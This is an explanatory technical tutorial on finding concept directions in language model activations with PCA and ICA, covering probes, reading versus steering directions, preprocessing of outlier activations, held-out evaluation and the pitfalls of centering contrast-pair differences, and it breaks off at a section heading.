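# PCA and ICA for finding concept directions in language models, and how to measure probe efficiency

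## Activations, directions and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that rewrite a large table of measurements as scores along a set of directions. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small neural network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers now apply both methods to large language models, whose internal states are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Some of the resulting directions track things a person can name, such as sentiment, truth or topic.

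### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. Nearly all current models are transformers, and in a transformer the usual place to look is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum. If $h_0$ is the vector the model first assigns to a token, then after layer $\ell$ the residual stream holds

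$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where the attention part of a layer moves information between tokens and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. The length of the vector, its width $d$, runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So it makes little sense to ask what the 212th number in this vector means. A direction, which may mix all $d$ numbers, is a better candidate for representing a concept.

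Studying directions requires many activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) recorded one million per layer in each of three small models, at token positions they picked at random from a public text collection. Stacked as rows, $n$ activations of width $d$ form an $n \times d$ matrix. For GPT-2 Small, where $d$ is 768, the matrix for one layer contains 768 million numbers.

### A worked example in two dimensions

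Four invented activations of width 2 are enough to show the arithmetic. They come from four product reviews.

| Review | Activation | Minus the mean | Score along $u_1$ | Score along $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, favourable | (9, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| B: long, unfavourable | (7, 9) | (2, 4) | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| C: short, favourable | (3, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| D: short, unfavourable | (1, 3) | (−4, −2) | −4.24 | −1.41 |

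The mean of the four activations is (5, 5), and the third column shows the centered activations, with this mean subtracted. A direction is a vector of length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products to get a single number. For example, review A's centered activation projects onto $u_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ to give $(4 + 2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$. The last column lists the projections of the centered activations onto $u_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

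The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its diagonal holds the variances, here $(16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10$ for each coordinate. Off the diagonal stands the average product of the two coordinates' deviations from the mean, which is 8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), so $u_1$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 18. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so $u_2$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue equals the variance of the scores along its eigenvector, which matches the table, since 4.24² ≈ 18 and 1.41² ≈ 2. The total variance is 20, and 90% of it lies along $u_1$. In this example, $u_1$ tracks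 the length of the review, while sentiment varies only along $u_2$, which has the other 10% of the variance.

If the texts are labeled, we can look for the sentiment direction without computing eigenvectors. The difference of means is the mean activation of the texts with a concept minus the mean activation of the texts without it. Here it is (6, 4) − (4, 6) = (2, −2), which points along $u_2$.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe learns a vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and predicts that the concept is present when $w^\top h + b$ is above zero. In the example, $w = (1, -1)$ with $b = 0$ classifies all four reviews correctly, which no threshold on either coordinate alone can do. A good score shows that the activations carry information about the property. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a good score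 doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its output, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in activation space. An early sign came from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as though one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such findings depend on the test. One set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

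The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses, and it looks false. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and several represent numbers on a spiral when they add. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction can distinguish all seven days. The weak form covers only some concepts, and many examples support it, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. But it's hard to see what could refute the weak form, since any concept that fails can be treated as one it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

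A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is described. Neel Nanda and others studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A weak probe result may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong description.

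### Linear storage and linear readout

"Stored as a direction" runs together two claims, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Linear storage means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is the vector along which the model writes it. Linear readout means that for each concept there is some vector $b_i$ whose product with $h$ gives back $z_i$, up to a small error $\epsilon$.

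Storage doesn't guarantee readout, because a model may store far more concepts than it has dimensions. (The name for this is superposition.) The vectors $a_i$ cannot then all stand at right angles, and reading one concept picks up some of the others:

$$b_i^\top h = z_i\, b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, b_i^\top a_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, which stays manageable only if few concepts are active at once. Suppose at most $k$ of the $m$ concepts are active. Classical results show that a width of about $k \log(m/k)$ is enough if any readout method is allowed, including nonlinear ones. For linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that the width must grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$, and that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ suffices.

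The width a linear reader needs grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts, $k$. All $k$ concepts can leak into one reading, so each leak has to stay below about $\epsilon/k$. Packing $m$ vectors so that no two overlap by more than $\mu$ takes a width of about $(\log m)/\mu^2$, and substituting $\epsilon/k$ for $\mu$ gives $k^2 (\log m)/\epsilon^2$. Doubling the number of active concepts nearly quadruples the width for a linear reader, but only roughly doubles it for a nonlinear one. In both cases, the number of stored concepts can still grow exponentially with the width.

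These are worst-case bounds over every possible combination of $k$ concepts, so a probe that only has to work on ordinary text may need less. The gap still matters for PCA and ICA because their scores are linear readouts, and a concept can be present in an activation but hard to recover from any one score.

### Reading a concept and writing it

When two concepts overlap, the vector that reads a concept best is not the vector that writes it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on it, suppose the model writes "cat" along $a_\text{cat} = (1, 0)$ and "happy" along $a_\text{happy} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are about 53 degrees apart. A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 1 has the activation

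$$2 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).$$

Projecting this onto $a_\text{cat}$ gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. The vector $b_\text{cat} = (1, -0.75)$ is at right angles to $a_\text{happy}$, so it gives $2.6 - 0.6 = 2$, the correct strength of "cat". Similarly, $b_\text{happy} = (0, 1.25)$ gives 1, the correct strength of "happy".

Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations while it runs, to try to change what it writes. Adding $a_\text{cat}$ raises the strength of "cat" by 1 and does not change "happy". Adding $b_\text{cat}$, the best vector for reading "cat", raises "cat" by about 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by about 0.94, so it is less precise for steering.

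A concept's reading and writing directions can differ much more than in this example. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two vectors are nearly at right angles for every concept and linear readout still works. If all the vectors must have length close to 1, though, the two directions nearly coincide.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish writing vectors from reading vectors by how they transform when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the first entry of a writing vector must also double, but the first entry of a reading vector must halve to keep its score the same. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of $d$ numbers. Yao and colleagues also observe that PCA, unlike the difference of means, needs a fixed notion of length and angle, because it ranks directions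 by variance and stretching a coordinate can change that ranking.

In practice the difference of means tends to be closer to the writing direction. In the cat example, if happy texts are equally common with and without cats, "happy" cancels out and the difference of means points along $a_\text{cat}$. The Fisher discriminant, $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, is a better reader because it corrects for the variation that "happy" causes among texts of the same class. Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. In a real model $\Sigma_W$ usually has no inverse, because there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to make it invertible. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means, and smaller values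 correct more strongly for the variation within classes.

They measured reading and steering along this range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for sentiment. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Reading accuracy was the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best reading directions scored 0.96–0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60–0.89. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept.

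How well a probe steers a model compared with the difference of means depends on the concept. The best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, while the best sentiment probe steered about as well.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, reports a similar mismatch in one model. The direction that best separated the classes barely changed the model's behaviour, whereas an average of several probes changed it a lot. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this the predict/control discrepancy. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had already given probing and steering separate formal definitions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They connected the two using a specially chosen inner product, but Lee and colleagues note that this theory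 covers only a model's last layer.

PCA avoids the issue only in the narrow sense that it uses the same vector to compute a score and to rebuild the activation from it. This works because its components are at right angles. ICA components generally aren't, so Liu and Han use a "reading map" to turn activations into scores and a separate "writing map" to turn scores back into activations.

### Sparse autoencoders and the two questions

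The method that PCA and ICA most often compete with is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, several times longer than $h$ and mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ by adding up one vector per active feature. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

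$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the sum of the strengths (here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty), so that most of them fall to zero. An SAE also reads with one set of vectors, in the encoder, and writes with another, in the decoder. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused some confusion about which set holds a feature's "true" direction. On their account a feature simply has both.

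PCA and ICA return at most $d$ directions and need neither labels nor a large dictionary. PCA ranks directions by variance, while ICA finds directions along which the scores are as far as possible from a bell curve. Neither criterion is defined in terms of a concept such as sentiment or truth, and in the four-review example the direction with the most variance had nothing to do with sentiment. Which directions do PCA and ICA return in a real model, and do any of them line up with a concept? How many dimensions, components, labels or bits does a probe need to read the concept from them?

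## Choosing and preparing the activations

PCA and ICA use only the activation matrix, so a component can only describe a way the matrix's rows differ. In the four-review example, the first component tracked length because the reviews differed most in length. If the matrix had contained only the two long reviews, A and B, the single component would have tracked sentiment.

### Three ways to build the matrix

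The broadest choice is a general text corpus, which Liu and Han used. They cut documents to 1,024 tokens and ran the model on each in full, so every activation they recorded reflects the text before it. This design suits an open question, such as what varies most in a model's activations on ordinary text, but it is poor for finding a rare concept, because a rare concept adds little variance. If a concept shifts the activation by a distance $\delta$ in a fraction $p$ of the rows, it adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. That is $0.25\,\delta^2$ when half the rows have the concept, but about 25 times less when 1% do.

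If we already know which concept we want, we can use pairs of texts that differ only in that concept and subtract one text's activations from the other's. In the example, A − B and C − D both equal (2, −2), so length cancels and only sentiment is left. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of PCA for such pairs, which differ in how they center the data. PCA may return a direction or its opposite, so they flip the sign if necessary to make texts with the concept score higher.

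The two passages in each pair must differ in little besides the concept. For concepts such as hedging and causation, Agarwal (*PoolBench*, 2026) rewrote each passage without the relevant marker words and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length. Subtracting the activations of one version from those of the other then cancels the topic but keeps anything the rewriting always changes, so a "hedging" direction from these pairs might only track the word "perhaps".

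In the third design, each row is the mean activation over many texts that express one concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations within each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. To reduce unrelated variation, they also computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text and removed enough of the top ones to account for half the variance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a similar matrix from 275 characters that a model can play.

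Averaging removes most of the variation within each concept, so the components describe how the listed concepts differ. The components therefore depend on which concepts are listed. A matrix of 171 emotions has at most 170 components after centering, and adding fifty words for kinds of anger would shift the leading components towards anger.

### Which layer

A probe can classify statements well at one layer by using something other than the intended concept. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model, on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city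 of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they nearly always scored false statements higher than true ones. The same direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues traced the failure to a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that ignores negation. The best layer also depends on the task, since the truth of arithmetic statements became readable at much later layers than the truth of simple facts.

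Test scores on data like the training data can hide how poorly a layer's probes transfer to other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On data like the training data, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and last-layer probes 0.52. On other datasets and tasks, middle-layer probes averaged 0.27 and last-layer probes 0.06. Agarwal chose layers by how well probes separated the training passages, which for Llama-3.1-8B meant layer 31, close to the output. That is reasonable if the direction will only be used on similar text. Otherwise it is safer to fit directions at several layers and compare them on different text.

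### Which tokens, and how to pool them

In these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Poulis and colleagues used that activation, and ended every statement with a full stop so that the last token was always the same.

The main alternatives pool over tokens. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), mean pooling dilutes a concept that appears in only a few tokens because it weights every token equally. Max pooling preserves such a concept by keeping the strongest value, but it is sensitive to outliers. Of the three classification tasks in that study, max pooling performed best on two and last-token pooling on one.

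Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models, mostly with passages of 300–500 tokens. A window-based rule called hierarchical pooling had the best average AUROC, at 0.780. The plain mean scored 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. The first token scored 0.502, necessarily near chance, because none of the passage comes before it. The choice of rule mattered more on concepts of medium difficulty, where the best rule beat the last token by 0.04–0.11. Stacey and colleagues again found a difference mainly on unfamiliar data, where averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.27 and using only its last token scored 0.20. On familiar data, the scores were 0.58 and 0.57.

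Pooling also changes what PCA finds. If token-to-token variation were independent, averaging 400 tokens would divide its variance by 400 and leave the differences between texts intact. Neighboring tokens are related, so the actual reduction is smaller, but components of pooled activations still tend to reflect whole texts, while components of single-token activations may reflect individual words. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens is harder to justify than averaging, because it can combine values from different tokens into a vector that never occurred in the model. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary for the residual stream.

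Fitting and scoring should use the same rule for choosing tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions at the last token and then scored texts by the highest score at any token. This lowered AUROC in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10. The paper didn't test directions fitted on all the tokens, which might have done better.

### A few coordinates and a few tokens

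Raw activations are usually very uneven. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measures one sign of this, anisotropy, as the average cosine similarity between the activations of random pairs of tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, an older language model, the average was 0.98, and a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of it. Such coordinates have means far from zero and unusually high variance. Centering removes only the means, so these coordinates can still dominate the first principal components.

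Massive activations cause a related problem. They are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first token of the text. These tokens are often also attention sinks, which many attention heads weight heavily regardless of what the tokens mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early layers add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them along, and a few late layers cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at layer 2 and last until layer 31 of 32. This range includes the middle layers that otherwise look best for finding concepts.

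A small number of these tokens is enough to take over a PCA. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, which all have length 1. Variance depends on squared length, so this token contributes $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the other 999 contribute 999 together. Its share is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 999} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}999} \approx 91\%.$$

Centering the activations barely reduces the outlier's effect. If the ordinary activations average to zero, the mean of all 1,000 has length 0.1, and subtracting it lowers the total squared length only from 10,999 to 10,989. The first component still points almost exactly along the one long activation, so 91% "explained variance" means only that the data contained an outlier.

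These numbers are realistic. In documents of at most 1,024 tokens, at least one position in 1,024 is a first token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found first-token activations at least a hundred times as long as the others. They also proved that, in general, some direction holds at least $M + \alpha R$ of the total squared length before centering, where $M$ is the squared length of the long activation, $R$ is the total squared length of the rest, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the rest line up with the long one. When they removed the part of the first layer that creates the long activation in Llama 3 8B, the variance was no longer concentrated in one direction.

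For PCA, it is better to correct extreme coordinates in the recorded activations than in the running model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that holding the three most extreme coordinates at a fixed value inside GPT-2, Pythia and Llama made all three predict text worse.

### Comparing the remedies

The second column of this table applies each remedy to the same 1,000 activations.

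| Remedy | Share left to the long activation | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% of the total | Nothing, but the outlier sets the first component |
| Drop the token | 0% | Whatever the model represents at such tokens |
| Clip its length to 3 | 0.9% of the total | How far the token lay beyond the limit |
| Scale every activation to length 1 | 0.1% of the total | All differences in length |
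| Standardize each coordinate | Still about 91% of a coordinate where it spikes | The original variances, by which PCA ranks directions |

Dropping tokens with massive activations is the simplest remedy and usually the best one to try first. A limit on the activation vector's norm catches more of these tokens than a rule that drops only the first token, because delimiters later in the text can also have massive activations. Clipping should scale down the whole vector, because clipping each coordinate separately also changes the vector's direction.

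Scaling to unit length makes each score depend on everything else in the activation. If an activation contains "cat" at strength 2 and nothing else, it is (2, 0), and its "cat" score after scaling is 1. Adding an unrelated concept of strength 2 at right angles gives (2, 2), and the scaled "cat" score falls to 0.71, although the strength of "cat" hasn't changed. Liu and Han accept this drawback because scaling helps ICA converge at more layers. Scaling doesn't remove anisotropy, because activations that all point in roughly the same direction still do so at length 1.

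Standardizing means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity. Standardizing gives every coordinate the same variance, but outlying tokens remain outliers. If a coordinate is 100 at one token and about ±1 at the other 999, its standard deviation is about 3.3, so that token is still about 30 standard deviations from the mean. Standardizing also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, whether or not they carry useful information.

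### What to hold out

A test on new sentences is not enough if those sentences share a template with the training data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied a direction meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël combined six wordings that announce a test with six that announce ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. Two directions from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Holding out tasks alone would have made the direction look almost perfectly stable. Adding more tasks wouldn't have revealed the dependence on wording, since a single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

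*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that a probe meant to detect tests may be detecting their format. When everyday requests were rewritten in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions, a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on data in which format and purpose varied independently reduced this error rate to 7.2%. Similarly, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites improved truth probes on other datasets.

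Topic and source need the same care. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a prompt on 29 datasets, holding out one dataset at a time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25–0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them. Some of Agarwal's scores may also partly reflect the source of the texts. Code documentation reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but the texts without the concept were Reddit posts, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart.

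Both texts in a matched pair should be on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise a probe can memorize one text and wrongly give the other the same label. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the wording memorized statements about cities, then scored 0.35 on their negated versions, where guessing gives 0.5. Splitting pairs could also explain why four of Agarwal's rewritten concepts had AUROCs of only 0.39–0.41.

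A classifier that sees only the wording of each statement is a useful baseline for any transfer test. *How High Is 0.6?* trained one on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements. It got every answer wrong, presumably because a rule like "a big first number means true" gives the wrong answer when the comparison is reversed. On the same transfer, a published truth probe scored 0.07 in Llama-2-13B, hardly better than the wording-only classifier, and 0.55 in Llama-2-70B.

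A single test set can't cover all of this, so Stacey and colleagues use a series of increasingly distant ones, from the training dataset to other datasets and then other tasks. The means, clipping limits and components should come only from the training texts.

### What to record

Small omissions make a fit hard to repeat. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as which layers counted, whether to drop blank tokens, where to cut long prompts and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the resulting scores, more than any other single factor, including the model. A usable record therefore includes:

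- the exact model version, the layer, and the point within the layer (for GPT-2's last layer, the Hugging Face library returns activations after a final normalization step, unlike those from earlier layers);
- the texts or their source, the full wording of every template including line breaks, the maximum length and the random seed;
- the token positions, the tokens dropped and the pooling rule, for both fitting and scoring;
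- every centering, clipping and scaling step in order, with the limits and the stored means;
- the number of rows, and the largest and median activation lengths before and after cleaning;
- how the held-out texts differ in template, topic and source, and how the split handled duplicates and pairs.

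## Finding a concept direction with PCA

Researchers looking for concepts usually run PCA on differences between activations instead of on the activations themselves, because the direction in which activations vary most may not correspond to a concept.

### From greatest variance to eigenvectors

Take $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their mean already subtracted, and a direction $u$ of length 1. The scores $u^\top x_i$ average to zero, so their variance is

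$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u^\top x_i)^2 = u^\top \Sigma\, u,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. PCA looks for the $u$ that makes this as large as possible. The length of $u$ has to stay at 1, because doubling $u$ would otherwise quadruple the variance. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives the expression $u^\top \Sigma u - \lambda(u^\top u - 1)$, and setting its gradient to zero gives

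$$\Sigma u = \lambda u.$$

So every candidate is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue, $u^\top \Sigma u = \lambda$. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

In the four-review example, the variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ to $u_1$ is $18\cos^2\theta + 2\sin^2\theta$. It falls from 18 along $u_1$ to 10 along the first coordinate, which is 45 degrees away, and to 2 along $u_2$.

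Software usually finds the components through the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centered matrix as $X = U S V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions at right angles to each other, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. Since $\Sigma = X^\top X / n = V (S^2/n) V^\top$, the columns of $V$ are the principal components and each eigenvalue is $s_j^2/n$. For the four reviews, $s_1^2 = 72$ and $s_2^2 = 8$, and dividing by 4 gives back 18 and 2. (Many libraries divide by $n-1$, which changes the eigenvalues slightly and the directions not at all.)

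The whole procedure is short:

1. Clean the activations, subtract the mean $m$ of the training rows, and store $m$.
2. Compute the SVD of the centered matrix. With fewer rows than dimensions, there are at most $n-1$ components.
3. Keep the first $k$ columns of $V$.
4. Score a new activation $h$ as $v_j^\top (h - m)$, with the stored mean.
5. Choose the sign of each component, since $v_j$ and $-v_j$ have the same variance.
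6. Test the scores against the concept on held-out texts.

If the matrix is too large for memory, you can add up $X^\top X$ in batches and compute its eigenvectors. For a million activations from GPT-2 Small, this means storing about 590,000 numbers instead of 768 million.

### Running PCA on differences

In ordinary text, many other things usually vary more than the concept of interest. Taking differences between matched texts reduces this other variation.

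Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called linear artificial tomography (LAT) in *Representation Engineering*. They wrap each text in a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of some concept, such as happiness, and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They take differences between the activations of pairs of texts, run PCA on the differences, and use the first component as a "reading vector". For behaviours such as honesty, they run the same text under two opposite instructions and record the activations throughout the response. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

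The choice of pairs matters more than the subtraction. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two activations drawn at random from the same set, the average of $(h_i - h_j)(h_i - h_j)^\top$ is $2\Sigma$, twice the covariance of the activations. With enough random pairs, PCA on the differences therefore returns the same components as PCA on the activations. Taking differences helps only when the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept, and Zou and colleagues report better results with such pairs.

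TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three Llama 2 chat models, LAT chose the right answer 57–61% of the time on average, depending on the texts used to fit it. One set of texts was five examples written by a model, with five more used to choose the sign and the layer. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time, and asking the model to rate each answer was right 47% of the time. Both of these baselines rely on the model's outputs, so the result is better evidence for reading activations than for PCA in particular.

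### Contrast pairs without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had a stronger reason to use PCA. They wanted to recover what a model represents as true even where people can't judge the answers, which rules out training on human labels. For each yes-no question, they built one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The difference between the two activations has a simple structure:

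$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = s + t_i\,\delta + e_i.$$

Here $s$ is the effect of the word "Yes" instead of "No", $\delta$ is the difference between a true text and a false one, and $e_i$ is everything else. The number $t_i$ is $+1$ if the right answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No".

The word itself is likely to be the largest difference, so Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". This is the same as subtracting the mean difference from each difference. If $\bar t$ is the average of $t_i$ and the $e_i$ average to zero, what remains is $(t_i - \bar t)\,\delta + e_i$. This removes the effect of the word and keeps a truth term with variance $(1 - \bar t^{\,2})\|\delta\|^2$. That variance is $\|\delta\|^2$ if half the answers are "Yes", but only 36% of that if 90% are. The experiment used balanced datasets, but an unlabelled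 dataset in real use may not be balanced.

The method then answers each question by whether its difference scores above or below zero on the first component. Over ten datasets and five models, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the paper's main method, trains a linear probe so that the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to one and lie far from one half. CCS reached 71.2%. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so a good deal of linearly readable information lay outside the first component.

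CCS and PCA use the same pairs and centering but differ in almost everything else. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) points out that their similar scores suggest much of their performance comes from the pairs. But the pairs can't guarantee that the first component represents truth. Once centering has removed the "Yes"/"No" difference, the next most prominent difference [may be something other than knowledge]. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to address this weakness.

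### The centering trap

Centering helped Burns and colleagues because the true text came first in some pairs and second in others. The same step can destroy the concept if every pair runs the same way. Suppose each difference is a text with the concept minus its match without it, so that

$$d_i = \delta + e_i.$$

If the noise $e_i$ averages to zero, the mean difference is $\delta$. Subtracting it from each difference leaves only $e_i$, so PCA returns the main direction of the noise. Most PCA routines, including scikit-learn's, subtract the mean automatically, so this can happen by accident. In the four-review example, the differences A − B and C − D are identical, so subtracting their mean leaves only zeros.

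Centering the differences between pairs before PCA can remove the concept direction, and reversing half of the pairs first can prevent this. For example, suppose four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the concept is the shift of 3 in the first coordinate and the second coordinate is noise. Centering turns them into (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the concept. If we reverse the last two pairs before centering, the differences become (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). Their mean is zero, and their variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so PCA returns (1, 0), the concept direction.

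There are three ways to keep the shift. One is to flip the sign of a random half of the differences, as in the example. Another is to enter both $d_i$ and $-d_i$ for every pair, which makes the mean exactly zero. The third is to skip centering and take the top eigenvector of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. With many pairs, all three give the eigenvectors of $\delta\delta^\top + \Sigma_e$, where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of the noise.

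The published recipes differ on this point. Zou and colleagues multiply every other difference by −1 when they study behaviours. For concepts, they take differences between texts in no fixed order, which has the same effect. Xu and colleagues describe two versions. The first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, which gives $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. These average to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The second runs PCA on the raw differences, which works only if the PCA routine doesn't subtract their mean.

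*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting the differences between correct and incorrect programs, centering them, and taking the first component. It mentions no sign flips, and without them centering subtracts the average difference, which is the signal PCA is meant to find. Yet the resulting directions often work well, and in one test they separated over 80% of held-out pairs. Either the implementation reverses some pairs, or the shift varies in size from one pair to the next. If $d_i = a_i\delta + e_i$, where the strength $a_i$ varies, centering removes only the average strength and leaves a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\|\delta\|^2$ along $\delta$. A centered fit can therefore succeed by accident, and it will do worst on the cleanest pairs, where the strength hardly varies.

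A quick check is to compute the cosine similarity between the first component and the mean of the differences. If it is near zero and the mean difference separates the pairs well, centering has probably removed the concept.

### Fixing the sign

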